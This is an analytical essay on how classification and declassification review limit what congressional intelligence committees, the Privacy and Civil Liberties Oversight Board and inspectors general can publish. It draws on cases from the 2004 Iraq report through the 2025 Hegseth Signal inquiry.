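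One likely reason is that senators often agree with the agencies. In July 2003 Graham asked the committee to publish parts of a congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks, including a section on the support that the hijackers had received in the United States. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, and its senior Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, refused without holding a vote. They wrote that they had heard from intelligence officials and reviewed the information themselves, and that releasing more could harm counterterrorism work. Graham saw this as deference to the executive. The two senators may have both agreed with the executive and deferred to it, because the officials who persuaded them worked for the branch that wanted the section kept secret. The executive branch released the section with some redactions in 2016, but that doesn't settle who was right, because the section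 could have been dangerous in 2003 and harmless thirteen years later.

Even a senator who doubts the case for secrecy has political reasons not to vote for disclosure. The committee has at most fifteen voting members, and the majority party has one seat more than the minority. If the President belongs to the majority party, a vote to disclose over his objection needs at least one of that party's members to vote against him, and probably several. Because the Senate floor vote is public but the information stays secret, a senator who voted for disclosure and lost could not tell constituents what the vote had been about, while the President could tell them that it had threatened national security. If the senator won and an informant later died, opponents would blame the vote whether or not it had caused the death.

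Fear of losing access is harder to assess. The clearest example is Ford's refusal to supply documents in 1975, which helped him to get the agreement that later blocked the official release of Pike's report. A standing committee has more to lose than Pike did, because it needs briefings every week, year after year. It is also better protected, because Pike's inquiry was about to expire, whereas a permanent committee can wait, hold up nominations and withhold approval of the agencies' budgets. Ford's refusal lasted only about two and a half weeks, and he gave way partly because members of both parties opposed it. A President might do better against a committee split along party lines.

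A simpler part of the explanation is that some committee members did not know section 8 existed. When reporters asked two of them about it in 2013, Ron Wyden, probably the committee's best-known critic of secret surveillance, said he had not known about it, and neither had Tom Coburn.

Their answers also bear on the argument that the power works without being used. Kate Martin, who directed a civil liberties group, told the same newspaper that release is "always negotiated" and that section 8 is one of the tools Congress can bring to the negotiation. She is right in principle. An agency that expects to lose a Senate vote should offer more of the text beforehand, though nobody outside the talks would see the effect. The two sides can settle when the leaders consult, when the President decides how much to oppose, or when the committee decides whether to refer the matter.

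But a threat works only if it might be carried out. Martin herself complained that over the previous decade the committee had failed to remind the executive branch of its power. The power can hardly have been central to bargaining by leading members who didn't know about it, although committee lawyers and agency officials may have known all along. The unused power probably helps a little, and would help more if the committee occasionally took the first vote.

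### What negotiation produced in 2004 and 2014

The Senate committee's 2004 report on Iraq suggests how much an agency will concede without a vote to override it. The committee found that many of the intelligence agencies' main judgements about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion were overstated or unsupported. The CIA, which bore much of the blame, also reviewed the text for secrets and first wanted to remove about half of it. After negotiations, the committee published the report in July 2004 with less than a fifth removed.

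The agency therefore gave up more than three-fifths of what it had asked for. Either its reviewers had initially marked far more than they needed to, or the committee rewrote passages to meet their concerns, and probably both. The severe conclusions survived, as Horowitz's did fifteen years later. Even so, the first round of cuts annoyed several senators so much that they proposed an independent board to rule on such disputes. The reduction fits Martin's view that committees have bargaining power, but it doesn't show that this power came from section 8. The agency had other reasons to give way, since the committee was unanimous, it was an election year, and the subject was the most controversial in the country.

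In 2014 the committee again chose to negotiate, voting in April to send the summary of its report on the CIA's detention and interrogation programme to the President for declassification. The report already used pseudonyms for CIA officers, but the CIA wanted to black those out too, because it worried that readers could identify an officer by combining passages that used the same pseudonym. The committee wanted readers to be able to link those passages, since otherwise they could not tell whether one officer or several had been responsible for a series of decisions. The dispute helped delay publication until 9 December, when the Democrats who had led the inquiry were weeks from losing control of the Senate. The committee gave up most of the pseudonyms in order to publish before that happened.

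### Selective release in 2018 and 2025

Republicans on the House committee cast the first successful vote to disclose under clause 11(g) on 29 January 2018, and it did not set Congress against the President. They voted to release a classified memo prepared for their chairman, Devin Nunes, which accused the FBI and the Justice Department of misleading the surveillance court about Carter Page. Neither chamber appears to have used its disclosure procedure before then, the Federation of American Scientists reported, citing the Congressional Research Service. At the same meeting the Republicans voted against releasing a reply by the committee's Democrats.

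The FBI said publicly that it had "grave concerns" about facts that the Nunes memo left out, and the Justice Department had warned against releasing it without a review. Neither could block the memo's release. President Trump declassified it in full, and the committee published it on 2 February.

The Democrats' memo, written under Adam Schiff, took longer to come out. The committee voted unanimously on 5 February to release it. Four days later the White House refused to clear it as written, citing passages the Justice Department had identified as sensitive. The committee could have referred the dispute to the full House, where Republicans had a majority, but the Democrats negotiated redactions with the FBI instead. The memo was released on 24 February, 22 days after the Republican memo it answered. Schiff had said the Republicans wanted to "set a certain narrative for a week or so".

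The difference in treatment does not prove that the redactions were improper. The Schiff memo was longer and described the FBI's evidence in more detail, so it may well have contained more that needed protecting. The delayed memo was also not more accurate in every respect, since it denied that officials had left important information out of the applications, and Horowitz's investigation later found that they had. But for three weeks the public had only one party's summary of secret documents. The documents remained classified, so nobody outside could check either memo against them.

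In July 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's Director of National Intelligence, released a report by the House committee's Republican staff that had been secret since 2020. It criticised the intelligence agencies' January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, particularly the judgement that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Trump win. *The Washington Post* reported the following month that CIA officials had wanted to withhold more of the text to protect sources and methods, but that Gabbard had overruled them with Trump's approval.

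This time the committee did not need to start a five-day clock, because the President wanted the report released. The CIA's objections in 2025 failed, as the FBI's had over the Nunes memo. The Justice Department's objections to the Schiff memo succeeded because Trump adopted them. In these cases an agency could keep a committee's words secret only while the President supported the agency. Presidents normally give that support, since they usually have little to gain from overruling their own intelligence officials.

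When a President overrules them, the public may still not get a fuller account. The Senate committee had reviewed the same 2017 assessment and endorsed it with support from both parties, but its April 2020 report was heavily redacted. Five years later, readers could see much more of the argument against the assessment than of the evidence for it. Some of the hidden evidence may be more sensitive than anything in the House report, but the officials who decided what to release worked for the President, who was one of the assessment's subjects.

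## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's statute, 42 U.S.C. 2000ee, requires it to make its reports public to the greatest extent consistent with the protection of classified information and applicable law. This duty doesn't cover information an agency has classified, and the Board lacks the committees' power to publish over an objection. The statute neither requires agencies to declassify anything for a Board report nor sets a deadline for their review. The committees can start a five-day deadline by writing to the President, but the Board cannot.

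If an agency refuses to release something, the Board can appeal within the executive branch, as an inspector general can. It can also send the full classified report to Congress, whose intelligence committees could vote to disclose it under their own rules. They do not seem to have tried this with a Board report.

### What the Board obtained in 2014

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the FBI, the NSA and other agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. This includes messages those foreigners exchange with Americans. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed documents about the programme in 2013, and the Board published a report on it in July 2014.

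POGO's *When the Administration Asks Itself to Declassify*, an article first published by the newsletter Secrecy News, describes how the Board prepared that report. Its staff could already see the classified facts, so they knew exactly what to ask for and why. They asked the agencies to declassify particular facts, and the agencies agreed to more than 90 percent of the requests and released over a hundred facts. The agencies made these decisions before the Board had finished its report, so none of them had its conclusions when deciding. The Board had expected to put some material in a classified annex but didn't need one.

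In an ordinary declassification review, an agency checks a draft against its existing secrecy rules. The Board instead asked the agencies to reconsider what needed to be secret. Because it asked early, the Board could still write around a fact if an agency refused to release it, which is harder for an overseer with a finished report and a deadline.

The agencies had several reasons to agree. Snowden had already made many related details public, and the Director of National Intelligence and other senior officials had called for more declassification. Peter Winn, the Board's acting general counsel, said that "a lot of political wind was at our back." The requests also came from inside the executive branch, so officials were less likely to treat them as an attack than requests from Congress or the public. And the agencies stood to gain from some of the releases. David Medine, the Board's chairman,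 said the new facts would help to "clarify some public misconceptions", and an agency that thinks the public overestimates its surveillance has good reason to release such facts.

This is the best example of cooperation between the Board and the agencies, but the 90 percent figure is a share of what the Board requested, and its staff may not have asked for facts they expected the agencies to refuse. The report was also fairly favourable. It found the programme sound "at its core" and of "considerable value", though it made ten recommendations.

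Still, the agencies could not count on a friendly report. Earlier in 2014 the Board had published a report criticising the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. EFF, a digital rights group that sharply disagreed with the Board about Section 702, considers that report crucial in driving Congress to scale the programme back. The agencies released declassified facts even though they knew the Board could use them to criticise a programme.

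### Reports that came out late and in part

The Board has published other unclassified reports since then, including a second one on Section 702 in 2023. But three of its reports took about two to five years to reach the public and were released only in redacted form. The public received only the staff's recommendations from a fourth project.

| Subject | Completed | Public release | What came out | Who decided |
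|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | July 2014 | July 2014 | Full report, with no classified annex | Agencies, at the Board's request |
| Presidential Policy Directive 28 | December 2016 | October 2018 | Partly redacted report | The Trump administration first withheld all of it; the Board released it after review |
| CIA use of financial data | Probably by early 2017 | February 2022 | Redacted report | CIA, as originating agency |
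| A second CIA activity | No public date | February 2022 | Redacted staff recommendations | CIA, as originating agency |
| XKEYSCORE | December 2020 | February 2024 | Heavily redacted report | NSA, as originating agency |

Presidential Policy Directive 28 was Obama's response to the Snowden disclosures. Among other things, it required agencies to protect the personal information of foreigners whose communications they collected. The Board delivered its report on the directive to the White House and the congressional intelligence committees in December 2016. Two months later Senator Ron Wyden asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to publish the unclassified parts and declassify the rest as soon as possible. The Trump administration refused to release any of it, even with redactions.

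The Trump administration withheld the report mainly by citing executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep advice and internal deliberations confidential. Gorski (2018), in *The Trump Administration Is Hiding a Crucial Report on NSA Spying Practices*, wrote for the ACLU that significant portions of the report were unclassified. The privilege claim had some basis, because the directive had encouraged the Board to write a report for the President. But it let the White House withhold text that no agency considered secret.

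The journalist Charlie Savage requested the report in spring 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, and the ACLU did the same in July 2018. When the Board released a redacted version, Savage found, in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board releases PPD-28 surveillance report*, that the agencies had largely been following Obama's instructions before he gave them. Disclosing this was unlikely to do much damage, and withholding the report created a diplomatic problem, because the European Union wanted it for its yearly assessment of an agreement that let American technology firms transfer data from Europe. The administration may have cared more about the principle of confidential advice than about the report's contents.

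The CIA reports came from a project on Executive Order 12333 that the Board announced in July 2014. President Ronald Reagan issued the order on intelligence activities in 1981, and it governs surveillance abroad that Congress has left largely unregulated. The Board planned a public overview and classified "deep dives" into particular CIA and NSA activities. According to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017), the Board had intended to publish a report on the order by the end of 2016, but it did not. Its members hurried to complete several classified reports, including a deep dive, before departures left the Board with one member.

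When the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, requested the Board's reports on the order, the Board consulted an intelligence agency it did not name. It then replied that its deep dive was "neither segregable nor releasable", meaning that it could not separate out any part to publish. Patrick Eddington of Cato complained that the Board was letting the body it audited decide what the Board could distribute. A Board spokesperson replied that neither the current Board nor the previous one had expected the report to be unclassified, as Herchenroeder reported in *PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order* (2020).

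Less than two years after the March 2020 claim that no part of the report was releasable, a redacted report came out about the CIA's use of financial data against the Islamic State. It was almost certainly the same report, since the Board had not yet finished its NSA study in March 2020, and the other CIA project produced only staff recommendations in public. If so, the claim was wrong, or at least soon stopped being true. Some of the information may have become less sensitive, but releasing it still required a new decision, which the Board had no power to make.

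### LeBlanc's case against the NSA and his own Board

XKEYSCORE is an NSA system that lets analysts search huge stores of intercepted internet communications. The Board approved a classified study of the system, about 56 pages long, by voice vote in December 2020 and briefed Congress and executive branch officials on it the following March. According to The Markup, the Board's 2021 public overview of its work on Executive Order 12333 contained three paragraphs on the system. When a version of the study was released in 2024, Savage, in *PCLOB Releases Its (Very Redacted) XKEYSCORE Study*, found nothing newsworthy in it that had not come out in 2021.

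Travis LeBlanc, a Democratic member of the Board who opposed the study, wrote most of what came out in 2021. Board members can write separate statements, but these must also go through review. emptywheel's *The Republican PCLOB Cover-Up of NSA’s XKEYSCORE Use* dates LeBlanc's ten-page statement to 12 March 2021. It became public 109 days later, on 29 June, with some passages still blacked out. LeBlanc also wrote a statement on the CIA reports and, with fellow Democrat Ed Felten, another on the public overview.

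The study came out more than two and a half years after LeBlanc's statement about it. Until then, the public could read his criticism but not the study itself. Adam Klein, the Republican who had chaired the Board, called the study "detailed" and "comprehensive" but could not publish the text to support his claim. The New York Times' *Privacy Watchdog Board's Secret Report on N.S.A. System Fell Short, Member Says* (2021) pointed out that the secrecy made it difficult to judge between him and LeBlanc.

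LeBlanc blamed the NSA for some of the problems he found. In 2015 the Board had asked the agency for its legal analysis of XKEYSCORE. It received a 13-page memo dated 2016, when the system had already been running for years. The NSA later said that it had written earlier analyses, but LeBlanc wrote that it had not provided them despite the Board's requests. He also criticised the agency for having no privacy training specific to XKEYSCORE, and pointed to incidents in 2019 in which analysts had broken search rules. An NSA spokesperson replied that its lawyers had conducted appropriate reviews. An unnamed American official told The New York Times that the incidents were minor, such as a typing error that brought up the wrong person. The official also said that the agency was adding a lesson on XKEYSCORE on the Board's recommendation.

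The missing memos show that an overseer depends on the agency for information as well as for declassification. When an agency withholds a document, the overseer knows less, and releasing the overseer's report later cannot fix that.

But most of LeBlanc's complaints were about the Board. He said it had concentrated on how analysts searched the data and barely examined how the NSA collected it. It had not analysed whether the system worked or what it cost, which he considered a basic part of an oversight investigation, according to Vice's *XKEYSCORE Spy Program Revealed by Snowden Is Still a Problem, Watchdog Says*. He said it also had not looked at the use of artificial intelligence with the system or asked for specific information about the 2019 violations. The majority had also voted to leave out recommendations that he and Felten had proposed.

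Klein disputed much of this, saying that the Board had asked "hard questions" about collection, compliance and oversight. LeBlanc answered that the report contained "minimal" information about collection, without any analysis. Accounts of the vote also differed. Officials recalled no recorded opposition in December, while LeBlanc said that he had abstained, shocked that a vote was happening, and asked the next day to be recorded as a no. FedScoop reported that he was the only one of the five members to vote against releasing the study to Congress and the executive branch. He was not the only member who wanted more from the study.

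Redaction cannot explain the faults LeBlanc described. He had read the classified text, and nothing had yet been redacted for the public when he said that it read "more like a book report" than an independent analysis. The Board is also unlikely to have toned down its analysis to get it through declassification review if it expected the report to stay secret. Members might still have wanted to stay on good terms with the NSA, but there are simpler explanations in LeBlanc's account, such as a rushed vote and a majority that wanted a narrower study.

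He also criticized the Board for the secrecy itself, calling its unwillingness to seek declassification of the full report "inexcusable", as EFF recounts. The NSA does not deserve the blame for this, because the Board never asked. The heavy redactions of 2024 do suggest that the NSA would have refused to declassify much of the report in 2020, and a detailed account of how XKEYSCORE works could help the people it targets to avoid it. But the Board might have obtained more by asking for particular facts while it was still writing, as it had in 2014 for Section 702.

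### Control through appointments

In January 2025 President Trump changed the Board by removing members, without redacting its reports. On 21 January the White House told the Board's Democratic members to resign within two days or lose their posts. None resigned, and the White House dismissed LeBlanc, Felten and the Board's chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. The privacy group EPIC (2025) reported that only Beth Williams, a part-time Republican member, remained.

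The Board needs three members to conduct business. With fewer, it cannot open or close projects, though its staff can continue approved work, according to The Record's *Trump admin tells all Democrats on intelligence oversight board to resign*. LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that Williams could issue statements in her own name but not Board reports. However, the full Board had adopted a policy in October 2024 for periods when it had fewer than three members. Williams explained that the policy let staff keep producing reports and allowed their public release as long as one member remained. The dismissed members had therefore served on the Board that made the later staff reports possible, though they presumably did not expect a single member to oversee them for so long.

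LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025, alleging that the only purpose of the dismissals was to deny the Board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May, holding that Congress had created an independent Board and implicitly protected its members from dismissal without cause. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order, reasoning that the statute did not clearly limit the President's power to remove members. It also followed the Supreme Court's view that leaving a dismissed officer in power risks more harm than keeping a wrongly dismissed one out of office.

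The appeal was then on hold for *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), the Court's 2026 rulings on removal let presidents fire most heads of independent agencies at will. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a lawyer for LeBlanc and Felten told the appeals court in November 2026 that Congress had shown it wanted an independent Board by moving it out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting a crucial clause from its statute. After the Supreme Court's rulings, they may also have to persuade the appeals court that a body that mostly investigates and advises differs from one that enforces the law.

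The one-member Board's first big test was its staff report on Section 702, published on 2 April 2026, less than three weeks before the surveillance power was due to expire. The report was strongly favourable to the programme. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which welcomed it, reports that almost two-thirds of the President's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained information from the programme, and that the FBI followed its rules for searching for Americans in 98.5 percent of cases. The FBI's searches for Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 7,400 in 2025, and the staff worried that agents might now be too reluctant to search. But searches had risen by about a third between 2024 and 2025, according to figures the intelligence community released the same day, which complicates that worry.

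Critics objected more to who had produced the report than to its facts. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report", and the ACLU's Kia Hamadanchy described it as the work of one member hostile to civil liberties concerns, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The Board responded that its professional staff had followed the October 2024 policy.

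A full Board had also found the programme valuable in 2014, so the favourable conclusion does not by itself show that the dismissals changed the result. The difference from 2023 is clearer. That year, the Board's three Democrats recommended requiring court approval for the government's searches for Americans' communications, over the objections of Williams and another Republican. By 2026 all three Democrats had gone, leaving no majority to repeat the recommendation and nobody to write a dissent like LeBlanc's.

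Declassification affected the same report much less. The Volokh Conspiracy described one section, on using Section 702 to vet people who want to enter the country, as "somewhat opaque" because of the rules on classified information. Readers could still tell that the staff were asking whether the agencies were fully carrying out an expansion that Congress had ordered. When an agency's reviewers obscure a passage like that, somebody with clearance can still read it, and a later official can release it. If a President removes the people who would have written a passage, there is nothing to release. An override would help the Board against a reluctant agency but not against vacancies, and secure terms of office would not have made the XKEYSCORE report public.

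A Board with one member can still criticise an agency. In autumn 2026 its staff reported that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and clarity and had little effect on where resources went, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. The full report is classified, so the public has only a summary. The President's influence now also extends to reports that the Board published years ago. PCLOB's *Oversight Reports*, the web page that lists them, carries a notice that any portion inconsistent with a presidential order or directive issued since 20 January 2025 is "inoperative and discontinued", although the text is still public there.

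## Inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate and report to the agency heads, who can sometimes stop an inquiry. No agency head has that power over the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Working inside an agency also has advantages. The CIA's inspector general, for example, has a legal right to question the agency's employees and see its records on any programme under investigation, and the Director can dismiss people who refuse to cooperate.

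### When an agency head can stop an inquiry

Under the *Inspector General Act of 1978* (U.S. Congress, 1978), an agency's head generally may not prevent an inspector general from starting, carrying out or finishing an investigation. Congress made exceptions for agencies that handle many secrets. The CIA got a statutory inspector general only in 1989. *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General* (Kaiser, 1989) found that the new office had more autonomy than the internal one before it, but less than the offices under the 1978 Act.

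The exceptions for four inspectors general, as they appear in the U.S. Code, differ in who can stop an inquiry and how soon Congress finds out:

| Inspector general | Who can stop an inquiry | Grounds | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | CIA Director | Protecting vital national security interests | The Director's reasons, within 7 days |
| Intelligence community | Director of National Intelligence | Protecting vital national security interests | The Director's reasons, within 7 days |
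| Defense Department | Secretary of Defense | Preserving national security interests, if the inquiry needs sensitive information such as operational plans or intelligence | A statement from the inspector general within 30 days, then the Secretary's reasons within another 30 |
| Justice Department | Attorney General | Preventing the disclosure of sensitive information, such as intelligence or informants' identities, or significant harm to national interests | The Attorney General's written reasons, which the inspector general forwards within 30 days |

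The two intelligence directors can stop an inquiry on any subject, but they must give their reasons within a week. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the Secretary of Defense can intervene only on listed subjects, and Congress may wait two months for the reasons. The Justice Department's provision doesn't list starting an inquiry among the things the Attorney General may forbid, though an order to stop one soon after it starts would have much the same effect.

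An agency head who uses one of these powers must tell Congress, which makes the powers a poor way to hide misconduct. The inspector general can also tell the intelligence committees about a dispute. At the CIA, the inspector general's routine reports go first to the Director, who has 30 days to send them to the committees and may add comments. But the inspector general must report to the committees immediately if he or she cannot settle a serious disagreement with the Director, cannot obtain important documents, or investigates certain senior officials. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* imposes similar duties.

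The President can remove an inspector general but must first give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the Defense Department's, without giving that notice. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

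### Who decides what the public can read

None of the four provisions gives the inspector general the final decision on publication or sets a deadline for declassification review. The inspectors general of the CIA and the intelligence community must also write with "due regard for the protection of intelligence sources and methods" and include as few details about them as a report's purpose allows. The law therefore requires them to leave some things out before any reviewer sees the draft.

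The Justice Department's inspector general has long had his own practice of putting reports through the kind of review that the Carter Page report went through. In written answers to senators in April 2015, Michael Horowitz said he knew of no case in which his office had improperly disclosed a secret (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Questions for the Record from Senator Charles E. Grassley*, 2015). This could mean that the reviews work, or that his staff would have been careful without them.

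Horowitz also understood the Attorney General's power to stop an inquiry to include restricting the publication of a report. He wrote that an Attorney General had used this power only once since the office was set up, on a report about the Department's handling of cases connected with allegations that the CIA and the Contras, the Nicaraguan rebels it backed in the 1980s, were involved in the crack cocaine trade. The Attorney General held the report back for seven months, from December 1997 to July 1998.

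A named official had to take responsibility for the seven-month delay. But when an agency is merely slow to finish a classification review, nobody has to decide to delay the report, and the law doesn't require anyone to explain the delay to Congress.

### The delay of the Section 215 report

The Justice Department report on the FBI's use of Section 215 orders from 2007 through 2009 was delayed longer than the Contra report, although no Attorney General ordered the delay. Glenn Fine, then the inspector general, set out the report's scope in June 2010. His office would count the FBI's applications for business records, find out how agents used the records, look for improper uses, and check whether the FBI had adopted earlier recommendations. Much of the delay over the next four years was unrelated to declassification, and emptywheel's *Even as Congress Prepares to Legislate, Intelligence Community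 Stalling on Section 215* attributes part of it to the change of inspector general from Fine to Horowitz.

The final draft went to the NSA for classification review in June 2014. The report was about the FBI, but the NSA also relied on Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. Congress was then considering whether to end that collection, and Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015.

| Date | Event |
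|---|---|
| June 2014 | Horowitz's office sends the final draft for review |
| 18 November 2014 | A bill to end bulk collection fails in the Senate, two votes short of the 60 it needs to proceed |
| 10 February 2015 | Congress receives a classified version that still contains redactions |
| 15 April 2015 | The NSA delivers its final results, and the report goes to the FBI for a formal classification notice |
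| 13 May 2015 | The House passes a new bill to end bulk collection, by 338 to 88 |
| 21 May 2015 | Horowitz's office publishes the report |
| 23 May 2015 | The Senate blocks the House bill |
| 1 June 2015 | Section 215 lapses |
| 2 June 2015 | The Senate passes the House bill, by 67 to 32, and the President signs it |

The redactions in the February version are odd because the report was going to committees that could read classified text. DOJ OIG said it had sent the draft for review the previous June and still did not know when the review would finish, so it had decided to give Congress what it could. Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the reviewing agency had failed to review "significant portions" of the report. By then the delay was limiting what both legislators and the public could read.

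When Leahy asked why the review had taken so long, Horowitz replied that the NSA had not fully explained. There is no public evidence that the NSA stalled to influence a vote, and its reviewers may have been overloaded after the Snowden disclosures. The review of a second report, on the use of devices and orders to record the numbers a telephone calls and receives calls from, took even longer. The FBI and the intelligence agencies received a draft in February 2014 and finished reviewing it in April 2015.

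Both reviews ended about a month after Leahy and Charles Grassley submitted their written questions. The questions or the approaching 1 June deadline may have made the agencies hurry. The remaining work took weeks, after a much longer period in which Horowitz's office could not even get a completion date.

The delay probably had a small effect on the legislation. According to the published report, the FBI agents interviewed could not identify any major case development that came from Section 215 records, though they had found the records useful for developing leads and supporting other evidence. Senators might have wanted to know this in November, when two votes would have changed the result. But the report was mainly about the FBI's own use of the power several years earlier, while senators were mostly arguing about the NSA's bulk collection, on which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight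 Board had already published a critical report. Horowitz's office had also given Judiciary Committee staff a summary of its findings in June 2014. The public got no such summary, and the House voted eight days before anyone without a clearance could read the report.

Another of Horowitz's inquiries, into how the FBI used information from the NSA's bulk telephone records, would have been more useful to Congress. It was still unfinished in April 2015 because the FBI had not handed over many of the emails his office had first requested the previous October. He thought the delay especially serious because the 1 June deadline was so close. The FBI's delay in supplying documents may therefore have hindered Congress more than the NSA's delay in reviewing a finished report.

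Before releasing documents that Horowitz requested, the FBI's lawyers read them to decide whether he was legally entitled to everything in them. If they thought he was not, the Attorney General or Deputy Attorney General had to give permission. One of these officials had done so in every review up to then, but Horowitz argued that the law required no permission. Two of the inquiries were into whether the FBI had punished whistleblowers, and the legal office reading the documents would later have to defend the FBI against the complaints. More than six months after the requests in those cases, the FBI still had not produced the attachments to over a hundred emails. Under the current U.S. Code, an Attorney General who bars the inspector general from sensitive information must give written reasons, which go to Congress. This requirement doesn't help much when the FBI promises documents but takes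 months to deliver them.

### Text that agencies released later

When an agency releases a passage it once withheld, outsiders can ask whether it ever needed to be secret. The best opportunity to do so is the July 2009 report on the President's Surveillance Program, which President George W. Bush authorised after the September 11 attacks without the usual court orders. The inspectors general of five agencies and departments, including the NSA and the Justice Department, wrote the report together. The whole report was classified, so they published only a separate summary, as the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later recounted. The agencies declassified part of the full text in April 2015, after The New York Times sued under freedom of information law.

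Some of the released material was operational detail. The 2009 summary described the interception of international calls and emails, which Bush had acknowledged in 2005, but referred to the rest of the programme only as "Other Intelligence Activities". The 2015 version confirmed that these included the bulk collection of records showing who had called or emailed whom. By then, Snowden had leaked an account of these activities, and the Director of National Intelligence had officially acknowledged them in December 2013. The 2015 release therefore doesn't show that publishing the same facts in 2009 would have been safe.

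The legal reasoning is harder to judge. The summary had already reported that senior Justice Department officials refused in March 2004 to certify the programme as lawful, and had criticised the Department for relying at first on the legal analysis of a single lawyer, John Yoo. But readers could not learn what the officials thought was unlawful, because explaining their objection would have meant describing an activity that was still secret. Text released in 2015 linked the dispute to the bulk collection of email records, which the NSA had by then ended. An agency with good reason to hide an activity may therefore also have to hide much of the argument over whether it was legal.

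Withholding some of the criticism is harder to justify. The New York Times highlighted an FBI study in the 2015 version that sampled the tips agents received from the programme between 2001 and 2004. Only 1.2 percent had made a significant contribution, such as helping to identify a terrorist. A second study, of leads from the warrantless wiretaps between August 2004 and January 2006, found that none had been useful. Such figures would hardly help anyone avoid surveillance, though they might have encouraged people who already thought they were safe from it. The 2009 summary did include the general conclusion that the programme had played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, and that officials had difficulty naming specific successes. Readers had to wait six more years for the figures behind it, much as readers of Horowitz's 2019 report had to wait for the evidence in its footnotes.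 The inspectors general wrote the summary, so they may have left the figures out themselves rather than at the agencies' request.

The agencies later released more. DOJ OIG announced newly declassified text from the surveillance programme report, its 2007 report on national security letters, and its 2012 report on the FBI's activities under Section 702. Another DOJ OIG announcement covered the first two of these reports and a 2008 report on Section 215. Each new version has a cover page listing the pages or passages that changed, so readers can compare it with the earlier one. Some of the 2007 report's most damaging findings, which Sinnar described, had been public from the start.

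The later releases are better evidence of excessive secrecy than the first one, because the largest change in circumstances, Snowden's disclosures, came before any of the releases. DOJ OIG had described the April 2015 version as the last in a series of seven declassified reports, but during the same lawsuit the agencies twice found more of it that they could release. Some facts may have become less sensitive in the meantime, but it is more likely that most of the changes came about because the reviewers had been too cautious the first time and the lawsuit made them look again. Horowitz had helped by asking the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to reconsider the old reports, but he could not make them declassify anything.

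### The report on Hegseth's Signal messages

The Defense Department's inspector general had a different problem in 2025, because the official under investigation could decide whether the information was secret. On 15 March 2025, about two hours before American forces struck the Houthi movement in Yemen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent details of the attack to a Signal group chat to which another official had mistakenly added a journalist. According to DoD OIG (2025), the details matched material that the regional military command had classified as Secret and not for release to foreigners.

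Hegseth declined an interview. He said in a written statement that he had sent only an unclassified summary and that, as an original classification authority, he had "sole discretion" over whether information should be classified. OPB's *Pentagon watchdog finds Hegseth risked the safety of U.S. forces* (2025) reported that the inspector general accepted that Hegseth had the authority to declassify the details but did not determine whether he had done so before sending them.

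The finding against him depended on another rule, a Defense Department instruction that prohibits officials from using personal devices for official business and from sending nonpublic information over unapproved messaging apps (Defense One, 2025). Hegseth had used Signal on his own phone, so he had broken the rule even if nothing he sent was classified. According to CBS News, the inspector general also concluded that the messages had created a risk that the mission would fail and pilots would be harmed, and that Hegseth and his office had failed to keep official records as the law requires.

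This let the inspector general reach a firm conclusion without contradicting the Secretary about classification, but it left open the more serious question of whether Hegseth had shared classified information. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the report a "TOTAL exoneration" that proved he had not. The report did not prove this, but Parnell could claim it because nobody could show that Hegseth had not declassified the details, perhaps without telling anyone, before he sent them. If officials had to make a dated record whenever they declassified something, an inspector general could check whether and when they had done so.

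Hegseth's authority did not keep the report from the public. PBS's *Pentagon watchdog says Hegseth’s use of Signal app put U.S. personnel* reported that Congress received a classified version on 2 December, which legislators could read in a secure room at the Capitol. The public version followed on 4 December, according to *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth’s Signal Use* (McBrien, 2025). CBS News called that version unredacted, though the Department's file is labelled redacted. Much of the review must have taken place before 2 December, so its length can't be inferred from the two days between the versions.

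Because the inquiry concerned operational plans, Hegseth could have tried to stop it by citing national security. But the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the inquiry, and the inspector general would have had to tell Congress that Hegseth had stopped it. Withholding the messages as secret would also have been awkward, because Hegseth insisted that they were unclassified and *The Atlantic* had already published them in March. An inspector general investigating unpublished messages would be in a weaker position, because a Secretary could say that the messages were unclassified when he sent them but had since become too sensitive to publish.

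### A complaint about the Director of National Intelligence

An agency head can also affect what Congress learns before any report exists. An intelligence employee who wants to tell Congress about a serious abuse can take the complaint to the inspector general of the intelligence community. Under the current U.S. Code, once the employee confirms that they want the complaint to go to Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The complaint then goes to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees and may add comments.

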